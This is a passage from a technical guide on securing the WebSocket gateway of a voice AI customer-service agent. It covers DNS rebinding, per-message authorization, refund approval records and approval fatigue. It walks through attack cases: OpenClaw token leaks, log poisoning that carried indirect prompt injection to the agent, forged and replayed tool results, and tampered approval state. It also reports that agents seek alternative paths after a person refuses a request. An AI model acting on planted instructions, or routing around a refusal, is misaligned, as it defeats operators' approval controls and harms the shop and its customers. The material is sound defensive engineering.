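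AI tools have had this weakness too. MCP Inspector, a program for debugging MCP connections, didn't authenticate its clients properly, and van Ieperen reports that attackers could use DNS rebinding to run code on the developer's computer. Datadog Security Labs rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 and says version 0.14.1 fixed it on 13 June 2025.

### What each control stops

The table compares five controls. It assumes that the server applies each one correctly and that an attacker doesn't already control the user's account.

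| Control | Website in the browser | Another program on the computer | Another machine | DNS rebinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin check against a fixed list | Stops it | No effect: a program can forge the header | No effect: same reason | Stops it |
| Host check against a fixed list | No effect: a page can address localhost directly | No effect: a program can forge the header | No effect: same reason | Stops it |
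| Random token | Stops it unless the token leaks | Stops only programs that cannot read the token | Stops it if TLS protects the token in transit | Stops it unless the token leaks |
| Pairing confirmed by a person | Stops it if the person refuses | Stops it if the person refuses and the program cannot copy a paired device's key | Stops it if the person refuses | Stops it if the person refuses |
| Listening only on localhost | No effect | No effect | Stops direct connections | No effect |

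The two header checks don't replace a credential, because other clients can forge both headers. GitLab's *GHSA-g55j-c2v4-pjcg* (2026) describes how, without a credential, another program on the computer could change OpenClaw's settings through the gateway's WebSocket and thereby run commands.

A token gives some protection in every column of the table and doesn't rely on anyone's judgement, but it has to stay secret. The control page that leaked OpenClaw's token had legitimate access to it. Web clients should therefore tie each token to one gateway address and never send it to another, even if a link or setting supplies a new address.

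Pairing depends on the user's attention. A request that appears while the user is setting up a new phone is easy to judge, but one that appears at random should arouse suspicion. Showing the same short code on both devices helps the user see which device sent the request.

Listening on localhost is still a sensible default, since it keeps other machines from connecting directly. A reverse proxy, a server that accepts outside connections and passes them on, removes that protection. According to Vulners' *PT-2026-25083*, OpenClaw had another origin flaw in this arrangement, which let pages from untrusted origins connect through a proxy that the gateway trusted. OpenClaw Watch (2026), a site that follows the project, reports that version 2026.3.11 fixed the flaw in March. A server behind a proxy should check the original Origin header itself, even if the proxy has already authenticated the user.

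The shop's two servers need different defenses. The gateway is on the internet, so it should check the origin, require a login and set SameSite on its cookies. The helper on the supervisor's computer should listen only on localhost and accept only the expected Host names and the console's exact origin. It also needs a secret. The console is a web page and can't read the secret from a lock file, so the supervisor could pair the two once by typing a code from the helper into the console.

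### What browsers now block

For years, most browsers let any web page open a WebSocket to localhost without telling the user. That has changed during 2026. *Local Network Access*, a draft specification from the web standards group WICG, divides addresses into public, local and loopback. If a page from a public address tries to reach a local or loopback address, the browser asks the user for permission. Pages loaded over an insecure connection can't get permission. MDN's reference page *Local network access* lists WebSockets among the affected connections.

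Chrome introduced the prompt for ordinary web requests in version 142, in October 2025. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) describes the plan to extend it to WebSockets in version 147 on desktop and Android, but not in WebView, the Android component that shows web pages inside apps. Visualware (2026), whose network tests rely on local connections, confirms that the change arrived in April and also affects Edge, Brave and Opera.

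Firefox followed in the summer. CyberInsider reports that the protection has been on by default for desktop users since version 153 and has covered WebSockets since version 154. Mozilla's engineering record, smayya's *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, confirms that version 153 did not cover WebSockets. Safari is behind. *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, July 2026) proposed the check for WebKit, Safari's engine, with a permission that worked only in tests.

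In a browser with the full protection, ClawJacked and the attacks on Claude Code would work only if the user clicked "Allow". The prompt would have been less effective against OpenClaw's token leak. The control page usually ran on localhost and sent the token to a public address, and the specification does not restrict connections from localhost to public addresses. The user would have seen a prompt only when a public page later tried to connect to the local gateway with the token.

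The protection has other gaps:

- **The user's own network.** Chromium doesn't yet apply the check to pages that come from a local address. WICG gives the example of a public Wi-Fi login page that attacks services on localhost.
- **Page navigation.** van Ieperen found that the prompt stops traditional DNS rebinding, but also reports a newer variant that gets around it by opening a window, which the user may notice.
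- **Broad permissions.** The specification lets browsers decide how much one permission covers. A site that a user trusts with a printer may also gain access to an agent.

The prompt also doesn't protect the shop's gateway. The gateway's address is public, so a hostile page can connect to it without triggering a check.

### Whether browsers or servers should carry the duty

Under an earlier proposal, Private Network Access, the browser sent a preliminary request to the local server and went ahead only if the server's reply allowed it. This caused compatibility problems, and according to WICG the rollout ran into difficulties. It also offered no protection when a website and a local program worked together to track someone, because the program could approve the request. Under the current design, the browser asks the user for permission instead.

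Some developers object to browsers restricting access to localhost because their products depend on it. On WebKit's bug tracker in 2018, one developer complained that Safari's blocking forced customers to install a security certificate, which led to repeated calls with their IT departments. A year earlier, Alexey Proskuryakov had written on the same tracker that public pages were very unlikely to have a legitimate reason to reach localhost.

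Chromium's usage counter puts WebSocket connections to local or loopback addresses at roughly 0.1 per cent, and its developers think that fraud-detection scripts inflate the figure. That share is small, but it includes login tools and media servers that people rely on. In a crawl of 45,000 websites, van Ieperen counted 73 attempts by high-traffic sites to reach local addresses, and found that such requests came mostly from bot detection, developers' mistakes and sites contacting their own programs. Users who keep seeing prompts for these reasons may learn to click "Allow" without reading.

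The case for making the server responsible is stronger. A server's developer can specify which sites and programs may connect, while the browser can only ask a user who may never have heard of localhost. The server's checks also work in every browser, and its token can keep out clients that aren't browsers. WICG itself says that makers of local services remain responsible for their own defences even if every browser adopts the prompt. The best argument for the browser check is that many local servers are badly written and some will never be updated, so the prompt may be the only protection their users have.

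An agent's developers should therefore secure the server without relying on the browser's permission prompt, and then make sure that their own product works with the prompt. If a public web console needs to reach a program on localhost, the console should explain the request before the prompt appears. QZ, which makes a local printing program, warns that Chrome treats a prompt ignored three times as a refusal. A supervisor who dismisses the prompt out of habit could lose the connection to the local program and not know why.

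## Checking each message once the connection is open

A login at the handshake identifies the customer but doesn't establish which events that customer is allowed to send. On an ordinary website, the developer can protect the administration pages separately because they have their own addresses. An agent's WebSocket may carry chat, settings, tool results and administrative commands on one connection, distinguished only by a type field. If the gateway checks nothing after the handshake, any logged-in customer can send all of them.

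Forwarding events unchecked is especially risky because a model provider gives its client so much control. The client of an OpenAI Realtime session has full control of the conversation stored on the server, including the ability to add and remove items. If the shop's gateway forwarded a browser's events unchecked, a customer could insert an invented tool result or delete the turn in which the agent refused a refund. According to Invicti's *WebSocket security best practices and checklist*, a server must check authorization for each message or action, not only at the handshake.

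### Who may send what

The shop can write its rules as a table of parties and event types. The gateway identifies the party by the connection an event arrives on, never by a name or role inside the event.

| Event reaching the gateway | Customer's browser | Phone relay | Model provider | Parcel tracker | Supervisor's console |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's text | Own session | No | No | No | No |
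| Customer's audio | Own session | Own call | No | No | No |
| Playback position after an interruption | Own session | Own call | No | No | No |
| Agent's speech and transcript | No | No | Sessions it serves | No | No |
| Tool call | No | No | Tools on the session's list | No | No |
| Tool result | No | No | No | Open calls sent to it | No |
| Decision on a refund | No | No | No | No | Open cases, amount unchanged |
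| New login token | Same customer | No | No | No | Same supervisor |
| Change to settings or earlier messages | No | No | No | No | No |
| Any other type | No | No | No | No | No |

The order database and the payment service aren't in the table because they only answer requests that the gateway makes. Nobody may change the agent's settings over these connections. The gateway reads them from its own configuration, which staff edit through a separate service with a separate login, so a mistake in the table can't give a customer administrator access.

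The last row matters most over time because providers and developers add new event types. A gateway that refuses by default drops a new type until someone has decided who may send it, while a gateway that blocks only known dangerous types would let it through.

Outgoing events need a similar table. The safest approach is for the gateway to build each event in its own format, copying only the fields that the page displays, such as the agent's words and the status of a refund.

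### Five checks in order

For each event, the gateway checks size and schema, permission, ownership, sequence and freshness. The checks that use the fewest resources run first, and later checks use information that earlier ones have validated.

The gateway has to check a message's size before parsing it. Default limits differ widely between libraries. Gasper (2021), in *Re*, a post on the curl project's mailing list, mentioned a Perl library with a limit of 256 KiB and believed that Firefox's limit was 2 GiB. The shop should therefore set its own. A limit of 64 KiB holds about one second of speech in the format described earlier, plenty for a client that sends audio every 20 milliseconds. After parsing, the gateway can apply tighter limits to individual message types, such as 4,000 characters for a chat message.

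A schema formally describes the fields an event must have and the values they may take. For a refund decision, it might allow a case number, a version number and either "approve" or "reject". The gateway refuses events with extra fields because a later program might act on a field the gateway ignored. Arguments written by the model need the same checks. For example, a refund amount should be a positive whole number of cents, so that a negative amount or text never reaches the payment service.

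Next, the gateway looks up the event type in the permission table. This check blocks most attempts to send settings or tool results from a browser.

The ownership check covers every identifier in the event. A customer may send audio only to their own session, and the agent may look up an order only if it belongs to the customer in that session. The gateway should give the same error for an order that doesn't exist and one that belongs to someone else, so that customers can't use the errors to find valid order numbers. The protections in django-aws-api-gateway-websockets, an open-source package for Python web applications, include generic error messages, checks on connection IDs and a list of permitted event handlers.

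To check sequence, the gateway tests whether the event makes sense at this point in the session. When the gateway sends a tool call, it records the call's ID, the session, the tool, the server that must answer and a deadline. It accepts a result only if that server sends it, the call is still open and the deadline hasn't passed. It then marks the call as answered and rejects any later result with the same ID. If a result arrives after a cancellation, the action may have happened anyway, so the gateway should record the result for staff even if it doesn't pass it to the model as a current answer.

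A freshness check stops the gateway from processing a valid event twice. A browser that loses its connection may resend its last message because it can't tell whether the gateway received it. If the browser numbers its events, the gateway can remember the highest number it has processed in each session and ignore any event numbered at or below that. TLS prevents a network observer from recording an event and sending it again, so most duplicates come from the customer's own client, either by accident or on purpose.

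Refunds need protection against duplicates outside the gateway too, because the gateway could crash after paying and before recording the payment. The gateway should give each refund a unique ID and the payment service should pay each ID only once. Simultaneous requests create a related problem. Suppose a customer opens two connections and requests $50 on the same order through both. If each request reads the earlier total before either has updated it, both see zero:

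$0 + $50 ≤ $50, so both refunds pass, for a total of $100

The database must therefore check the total and reserve the new amount in a single transaction, so the second request waits for the first.

The gateway discards any event that fails a check. A malformed chat message is probably a bug, so the connection can stay open. But the shop's own page never sends a settings change, so if one arrives from a customer's browser, the gateway should close the connection and alert staff.

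### Why a forged tool result differs from a prompt injection

Suppose a customer claims a parcel never arrived. The agent queries the delivery firm and uses the result to help decide whether to propose a refund. The table shows four ways that result could mislead the agent.

| Case | What is wrong | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged result | The customer's browser wrote "lost in transit" and the delivery firm did not | Permission and sequence checks |
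| Replayed result | The firm wrote "not yet delivered" on Monday, and someone sends it again on Thursday | Sequence and freshness checks |
| Prompt injection | The firm's genuine record contains a planted instruction to the agent | Limits on what the agent can do |
| Dishonest server | The firm's own server answers the call with a false status | A second source of evidence for expensive claims |

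A forged result can consist of ordinary words, such as "lost in transit", so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't catch it. A better model won't help either, because the model can't determine who wrote the text. The gateway recorded which server had to answer, so it can reject a forgery from any other sender before it reaches the model.

A prompt injection passes all five checks because the delivery firm was entitled to answer, answered the right call and did so in time. No check on the event's origin will detect the planted instruction. A team that reports both prompt injection and forgery as "injection" may therefore spend its effort on filters and leave the forgery unfixed. According to Veracode's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, many current defences concentrate on the model, although the surrounding application may offer other routes to privileged actions.

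A false result can also affect later responses, because OpenAI sends the model the entire conversation for every response. A forged parcel status from the third minute remains in the input until someone deletes it or the conversation exceeds the model's limit. If staff discover a forgery, they should end the session instead of asking the agent to ignore it.

The August 2026 CoreBreak disclosure, addressed in AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), showed that the software that executes tools must also verify that each call came from a legitimate model turn. The shop's gateway can do this by accepting tool calls only on the connection it opened to the provider, and only as part of a response in progress.

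### OpenClaw's logs

Text from a refused connection can still reach an agent if the server logs it and the agent later reads the log. This was possible in OpenClaw. When a client disconnected before it had finished connecting, the gateway logged its Origin header and its User-Agent header, which names the client's software. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) explains that versions before 2026.2.13 neither cleaned these values nor limited their length. The client needed a network route to the gateway but no credential.

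OpenClaw's agent reads its own logs when a user asks it to troubleshoot, which made the log a route for indirect prompt injection. *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), by Eye Security, which found the flaw, reports that the log had space for almost 14,800 characters of injected text. It also cites scan data that appeared to show more than 10,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet.

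In Eye Security's test, the agent read the planted text, warned of a possible prompt injection and took no harmful action. The test shows that a stranger could put text in front of the agent, but the company could not reliably make an agent follow such text. Whether an agent obeys depends on the model and the wording, and Eye Security thinks a determined attacker might do better.

The Hacker News reports that OpenClaw shipped the fix on 14 February 2026. According to the security vendor Penligent, the gateway now removes control and formatting characters from the header values and shortens them before logging. This makes it harder for an attacker to make a header look like a separate log entry, but a short sentence in plain words could still reach the log. Eye Security says the flaw has no CVE number, so administrators who track only CVEs could miss it.

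*OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026) quotes an advisory in which OpenClaw correctly says that the impact is limited if users don't feed logs to a language model or other automation. But troubleshooting is a natural use for an agent, and Eye Security's staff came across the flaw while their own agent was troubleshooting. It is safer to assume that an agent will eventually read the logs. Eye Security suggested keeping raw logs that contain untrusted input away from agents.

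The shop's gateway can log a fixed phrase such as "origin not on list" and store the raw header in a separate field that only human investigators see. It can handle events that fail the five checks the same way, since customers write those too. Any agent that analyzes the shop's logs should have no access to refunds.

### When access changes during a session

A WebSocket can stay open after the login token used to open it has expired. If a customer connects with a token that is valid for 15 minutes and the voice session lasts an hour, a gateway that checks the token only during the handshake will accept events for 45 minutes after the token expires.

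The gateway should store the token's expiry time with the connection and set a timer. Shortly before the token expires, the browser obtains a new one from the login service and sends it over the open WebSocket. The gateway checks that the new token belongs to the same customer. If it belongs to someone else, such as a family member who has just logged in on the same computer, the gateway closes the connection, because the conversation already contains the first customer's data.

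If the shop dismisses a supervisor, their console should stop working immediately, even if their token hasn't expired. The gateway therefore needs a list of each user's open connections so that it can close them when an administrator disables the account. If the shop runs several gateways, all of them must receive the notice that the account is disabled, and one may miss it. Checking the supervisor's current rights immediately before each refund guards against this. If both measures fail, short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, which Invicti recommends, limit the damage.

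Closing a connection doesn't necessarily stop the work it started. OpenAI notes that with GPT-Live, an application's own background worker can keep running after the voice session closes. This is useful for a long coding task, but a refund could also go through after the shop has revoked the account that requested it. When the gateway revokes a user's access, it should also cancel their queued tool calls.

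| Moment | What the gateway checks again | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Token is about to expire | The new token is valid and names the same user | Close the connection |
| Administrator disables an account | All its open connections and queued tool calls | Close and cancel them |
| Client reconnects after a dropped connection | Origin, credential, owner of the session, last event number | Refuse to resume |
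| Client resumes an old conversation | Current instructions, tools and limits; status of unfinished tool calls | Start a new conversation |
| Refund is about to run | User's current rights, state of the order, refund totals | Refuse the refund |

A client that reconnects should go through the same admission routine as a new one. The gateway must also confirm that the requested session belongs to the user. If the old connection is still open, the gateway must close it so that two clients can't send events into one session.

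Resumed conversations can contain outdated facts. An order that was in transit yesterday may have arrived, and the shop may have withdrawn a tool or lowered a limit. The gateway should load the current settings and repeat any lookup that a refund depends on. If a tool call was in progress when the connection broke, the gateway should query the tool to find out whether the action happened before trying again.

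The gateway should build the restored history from its own records. OpenAI's example for GPT-Live starts a new session with a summary of the earlier task and its verified result, written as a message from the developer. If the gateway let the browser supply this summary, a customer could write instructions with the developer's authority. The gateway should also keep customers' words and tool results in their original roles. Copying a customer's gift message into the developer's summary would give any instruction hidden in the message more influence than it had the first time.

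### Floods, full memory and model bills

A client that stays within its permissions can still harm the shop by using too many resources. Every open WebSocket takes up memory on the gateway, even if the client sends nothing. The shop can close connections that don't complete their login within a few seconds and allow each customer only a few at a time. Limits by network address need to be looser, because everyone in an office may share one address. *WebSocket Security* recommends rate limits for each connection and for the whole service.

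The gateway should open the paid session with the model provider only after login. For example, OpenAI bills 15 seconds as soon as an application creates a GPT-Live session over WebRTC, and credits them once the session runs. At the current price of $0.05 a minute, 10,000 abandoned sessions would cost $125.

Oversized frames can fill the gateway's memory. *[WebSocket]Browser should have platform-specific limitations regarding the frame size* (Yin, 2012) repeats the WebSocket standard's example of a single frame of 2⁶⁰ bytes, more than a billion gigabytes. A program that reserves memory according to the announced length could fail after receiving only the first few bytes of such a frame. The gateway should check the announced length against its limit before reserving memory. It should also limit the total size of a fragmented message and the expanded size of a compressed one.

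Slow readers cause trouble in the other direction. If a client stops reading, the gateway can't deliver the agent's speech and has to hold it. A model can produce speech faster than anyone can listen to it, so a whole answer may be waiting within seconds. One minute of speech takes up 3.84 megabytes in base64:

64,000 bytes × 60 = 3.84 megabytes

1,000 slow readers × 3.84 megabytes = 3.84 gigabytes

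The gateway should limit undelivered data and close the connection when a client exceeds the limit. Silently dropping some audio would be worse, because the model's record would then include words the customer never heard.

Model charges can grow faster than the length of a conversation suggests. OpenAI currently charges $32 per million audio input tokens and $64 per million audio output tokens for gpt-realtime-2.1. A token here is the unit in which the model processes sound. The customer's speech uses one token per 100 milliseconds and the agent's speech one per 50 milliseconds. Suppose the two take turns speaking for 10 seconds each over half an hour. That makes 90 turns, each with 100 tokens from the customer and 200 from the agent. Because the model receives the whole conversation every time, the earlier audio counts again on each turn:

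New customer audio: 90 × 100 = 9,000 tokens

Repeated audio: 300 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 89) = 1,201,500 tokens

Input cost: 1,210,500 × $32 ÷ 1,000,000 = $38.74

Output cost: 18,000 × $64 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.15

The total is about $40, before any charges for text. The bill should be much lower in practice, because OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million tokens for cached audio, which it can reuse from an earlier response. If it could reuse everything from earlier inputs, the same conversation would cost about $2.50. But OpenAI doesn't guarantee caching, and a change to the instructions, the tools or an earlier message makes everything after that point count as new. A customer who could edit the conversation could increase the bill up to sixteenfold, which is another reason to refuse events from the browser that edit it.

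A cap on the input also limits the cost. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, the figure in OpenAI's example, the audio input for one response costs at most about 26 cents, even without caching. When a conversation exceeds the cap, OpenAI drops the oldest messages first, so the gateway must keep important facts, such as whether a caller has passed an identity check, in its own records. Switching to gpt-realtime-2.1-mini would cut audio prices by more than two-thirds. But OpenAI says its mini models are less effective at following instructions and calling functions, so the shop would have to repeat its security tests.

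The right limit depends on how the provider bills. In a Realtime session, OpenAI normally filters out silence, so an idle customer adds little to the bill and the shop should limit the number of turns. GPT-Live's voice charge covers every second until the session closes, including silence and time when the microphone is muted. A gateway using GPT-Live therefore needs an idle timeout, and it must close the provider's session when the customer leaves. GPT-Live's usage events report a running total, so the gateway should use the latest figure. Adding the figures together would cut off honest customers too early.

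The shop also needs a daily budget that covers all customers combined. Attackers with many accounts could use it up and leave honest customers without an agent, so reaching the limit shouldn't shut down support. The gateway can move new conversations to text chat or a human queue and let conversations already in progress finish within their own limits.

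## Making tool-call approvals hold

Only the supervisor's console can send a decision on a refund, but the gateway still has to match that decision to the right request. Suppose a supervisor reads a request for $80 and clicks "approve" just as the agent raises the amount to $300. If the gateway applies the click to whatever request is pending, the shop pays $300. An approval is a person's decision to let one specific tool call run, so the gateway has to record the call the supervisor saw and run exactly that call.

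### The states of a request

The gateway can keep every refund request in one of six states:

```
proposed --> shown --> approved --> run
               |           |
               +--> refused <--+

proposed, shown or approved --> expired
```

The model's tool call creates a request in the "proposed" state. The gateway checks the arguments, stores them and sends them to the console. When the console reports that the request is on screen, the gateway changes the state to "shown". It accepts a decision only after that. A supervisor can withdraw an approval until the refund runs. If nobody answers in time, the request expires and the refund does not run.

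The gateway changes the state from "approved" to "run" before it calls the payment service, using a single database step that only one process can complete. A crash can then leave a refund unpaid but can't cause a second payment. Staff can query the payment service to check whether the money moved.

"Refused", "run" and "expired" are final, so another attempt needs a new request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for alternative paths after a person denies a request. In the shop, if an $80 refund is refused, the agent could request $45 instead, which would normally go through automatically. The gateway should send any further refund request on that order to a supervisor, along with the earlier refusal.

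### The record for an $80 refund

A customer says that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent proposes a refund of $80. The gateway creates this record:

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use number | 4471-1 (case 4471, version 1) | A second decision or payment |
| Tool | `issue_refund` | Use of the approval for another tool |
| Arguments | Order 20418; 8,000 cents | A change of order or amount |
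| Session | Customer's session 552, tool call 17 | Use of the approval in another conversation |
| Approver | Supervisor 12, console connection 90 | A decision by someone else |
| Expiry time | 14:10, ten minutes after the proposal | Payment on outdated facts |
| State | Shown | A decision on a request that nobody has seen |

The gateway takes the approver's identity from the console's login. The decision event has no field for the amount, so the console can't change it. When the time comes to pay, the gateway uses the stored arguments and doesn't request them from the model again. It pays only under these conditions:

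state = approved, and version = latest version, and current time < expiry time

It also rechecks the supervisor's rights, the state of the order and the refund totals, because an approval doesn't override the shop's other limits.

If the agent raises the amount to $120 while the supervisor is reading, the gateway closes version 1 and creates version 2. A click on the old screen still sends the number 4471-1, so the gateway rejects it and the console displays the new amount.

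The console may also lose its connection before the supervisor decides. The browser may save a click made while disconnected and send it after reconnecting, when a different supervisor may have logged in. The gateway therefore closes the pending version of the request when the connection drops. After the console reconnects, the gateway checks the login again and shows the request under a new number. It rejects the saved click because that click carries the old number.

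If a customer's connection drops and they resume the same session, the request can stand until it expires. If they start a new session, the agent has to propose the refund again, since the new conversation may contain different facts.

When the same approval arrives twice, the first copy changes the state from "shown" to "approved". The gateway ignores the second copy and returns the current status. The payment service also uses the number 4471-1 as a unique ID to detect duplicates.

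### Enforcement, display and policy

The server that runs the tool has to enforce the approval decision. This is easy to get wrong with a voice agent because function tools in OpenAI's Agents SDK run wherever the session runs, which may be a browser that the customer controls. OpenAI tells developers to have these tools call a backend for sensitive actions, and its demo forwards refund requests to a server. That server must look up the approval itself, or the customer could skip the browser's check and call the server directly.

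The screen should show the arguments that will run, since a summary by the model may repeat a sentence that an attacker planted. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much this helps. They had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file that looked ordinary but contained the raw invoice data. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

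| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing the exact arguments helped, but people needed the history to see why a harmless-looking call was wrong. The evidence for the last step, the consequence statement, is weaker. After adjustment, the statement cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the estimate ranged from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

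Arguments can also hide what a call does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the person who approves it permits whatever code the script contains. An approval for a script should include a hash of the file, so that the approval no longer applies if the file changes before it runs.

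For the lamp refund, the console should show the order, the amount, the earlier refunds and the customer's own words, labeled as the customer's. The gateway can add a sentence from its records, such as "This brings refunds on the order to $80 of the $95 paid." If the agent's summary appears at all, it belongs below these facts.

The right to change the approval policy should be separate from the right to use the agent. OpenClaw's API let a single token hold both rights, and attackers could steal that token through CVE-2026-25253. In the shop, a supervisor can approve or reject the $80 refund but can't raise the $50 threshold. Staff change the threshold through the separate settings service, and changes apply only to new requests, so nobody can release a waiting refund by editing the rules.

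An "always approve" button blurs this separation, because one click changes the policy for later calls. The Agents SDK offers an option like this that lasts for the rest of the session. A supervisor who used it on the $80 refund would also approve a $500 refund requested ten minutes later. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices silently widen what the agent can do. The shop should leave the option out of its console.

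### How current kits carry approvals

Developers rarely have to build the whole exchange themselves. The Agents SDK pauses before running any function tool that the developer has marked as needing approval. The developer can also supply a rule that checks the call's arguments, for example to pause only for refunds above $50. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains how a program can save a paused run, collect the decision later and continue. In a voice session, the SDK emits an event and waits for the application to approve or reject the call.

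The Realtime API handles tools on remote MCP servers differently because it calls those servers itself. OpenAI's *Realtime with tools* describes how the API sends the client an approval request containing the tool's name, its arguments and an ID. The call waits until the client uses that ID to approve or reject the request.

With MCP elicitation, a tool server can ask the user a question during a call, and the user can accept, decline or dismiss it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server now ends the call by returning the question and some saved state, and the client repeats the call with the answer and the same state.

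AG-UI, an open protocol for events between agents and user interfaces, uses a similar pattern. According to its *Interrupts*, the agent's run ends with an interrupt, and the client starts a new run with the person's answer.

In the table, "developer" means that the documentation describes no such feature and the application has to add it.

| Binding | Agents SDK | MCP tools in the Realtime API | MCP elicitation | AG-UI interrupts |
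|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and arguments | Provided, unless "always approve" is on | Provided through the request ID | Server should add a digest of the request | Provided through the tool call ID, but an answer may replace the arguments |
| Session | One saved run or live session | Live session | Developer | Same conversation thread |
| Approver | Developer | Developer | Server must tie the request to the client and user | Developer |
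| Single use | Developer | Developer | Server must enforce it where needed | Agent must handle a repeated answer safely |
| Expiry time | Developer | Developer | Server should add one | Optional field |

The approver's identity is the detail most often missing from approval records. OpenAI's approval response for remote MCP tools has fields for the request's ID, the decision and an optional reason, but none for the person who decided. Cloudflare's example of an expense approval includes an `approvedBy` value and a seven-day timeout. The server should set `approvedBy` from the user's login, because a client could send any name.

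Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the server to tie each request to a user, but the answer comes through the client, and the protocol only recommends that clients include approval controls. A tool server therefore can't distinguish a person clicking "accept" from the client's software answering automatically.

MCP's saved state needs protection because it passes through the client. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a client that edits unprotected state to skip a confirmation and choose a different file to delete. The server can prevent this with an HMAC, a code computed from the state and a secret key. A client without the key can't produce a valid code for edited state. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, MCP's Python SDK seals the state and verifies it when the client returns it.

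Sealing the state doesn't stop the client from changing the arguments, because the client sends those again with the repeated call. A client could obtain approval for $80 and then repeat the call with $300. The sealed state should therefore include a digest (a short hash) of the original arguments, which the server compares with a digest of the new ones. The client could also send the same valid state and arguments twice before the state expires. Under MCP, a server that needs single use must enforce it itself, and Körbächer suggests a one-time identifier that the server records.

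AG-UI's recommended form for approving with edits lets the approver replace all of a tool's arguments. This is useful for an email draft but conflicts with the shop's rule that supervisors can't change the amount. The shop should leave out the edit field and have its server reject any answer that includes it, since AG-UI doesn't require the agent to validate answers. Where pending requests are stored also matters. TanStack, whose web development kit supports interrupts, says its stateless mode has no replay protection because the server rebuilds the pending requests from history the client supplies.

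AG-UI's *Interrupts and Resume* includes a draft of version 1.0, which isn't yet stable. Under that draft, people can abandon an expired interrupt but can't answer it, as in the shop's design.

With the Agents SDK, the developer must prevent the application from resuming the same saved run twice. If an approval may take days, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the run so that the matching code can continue it. This matters for security because a new release might do something different with the same arguments. For an agent that operates a computer, one approval can cover several actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking, so the approval screen has to list them all.

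The Realtime API's way of calling remote tools doesn't suit the shop's refunds. The client sets the approval requirement on the same connection that it uses to send approval decisions, so anyone who controls the connection can do both. Access to that connection can be limited to the gateway, but OpenAI would still call the remote tool directly, so the gateway couldn't check the refund totals just before payment. The shop should make refunds a function tool, which OpenAI recommends when the application is responsible for the approval checks.

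### Approving by voice

A caller can approve an action by saying "yes", but software has to decide what they said and meant. The transcript is approximate and may arrive late. If the gateway relies on the voice model's interpretation instead, the model is in effect approving its own tool call. Amounts are also easy to mishear, so a caller may think they are agreeing to fifteen dollars when the stored amount is fifty.

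A bystander or a voice on television can also say "yes." The sound arrives on the caller's connection, so checking who owns the session won't reveal that someone else spoke.

A caller also can't see the arguments, only hear them once, and may answer before the agent reaches the amount. The gateway can reduce this risk by having a speech synthesizer read a fixed sentence containing the stored order number and amount, so that the model doesn't choose the words. It should accept an answer only if the playback position shows that the whole sentence played. The client reports that position and a dishonest caller could falsify it, so the check only guards against honest mistakes. Asking the caller to press a key avoids speech recognition errors, but the caller still can't review the details.

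Approval on a second device solves more of these problems. The gateway sends the request to an app or web page where the approver has logged in separately, which shows the stored arguments and returns the decision with the single-use number. A code the person reads aloud to the agent is weaker, because it may prove only that they have the phone. If the shop uses codes, the message that delivers each code should state the order and amount, and the gateway should accept the code only for that request.

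MCP's URL mode does something close to this by sending the user to a web page outside the client for payments and other sensitive steps. The client's "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check separately whether they completed the step. It also has to confirm that the person on the page is the user it created the request for. If the page opens on the same computer as the client, malware there could interfere with both.

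A product can show approvals on a screen and keep the conversation in speech. OpenAI suggests displaying approve and reject controls when the Agents SDK emits its approval event. One of OpenAI's realtime demos receives the decisions as WebSocket messages and processes them on the server.

In the shop, a spoken "yes" is enough to confirm an automatic refund of $50 or less, because the money can go only to the original card and the daily limits cap the loss. A spoken "yes" never counts as a supervisor's approval. A supervisor who is away from the console should use an app that shows the request rather than phone the agent.

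### Approval fatigue and fixed rules

People who see many prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence by itself because most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

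The decline fits the fatigue explanation, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason so many testers approved the dangerous command, because more than four in five did so even early on. They were also working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

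Approval prompts also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of its 290 incidents, and that some users choose it to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software therefore shouldn't treat a series of approvals as permission to stop asking for approval.

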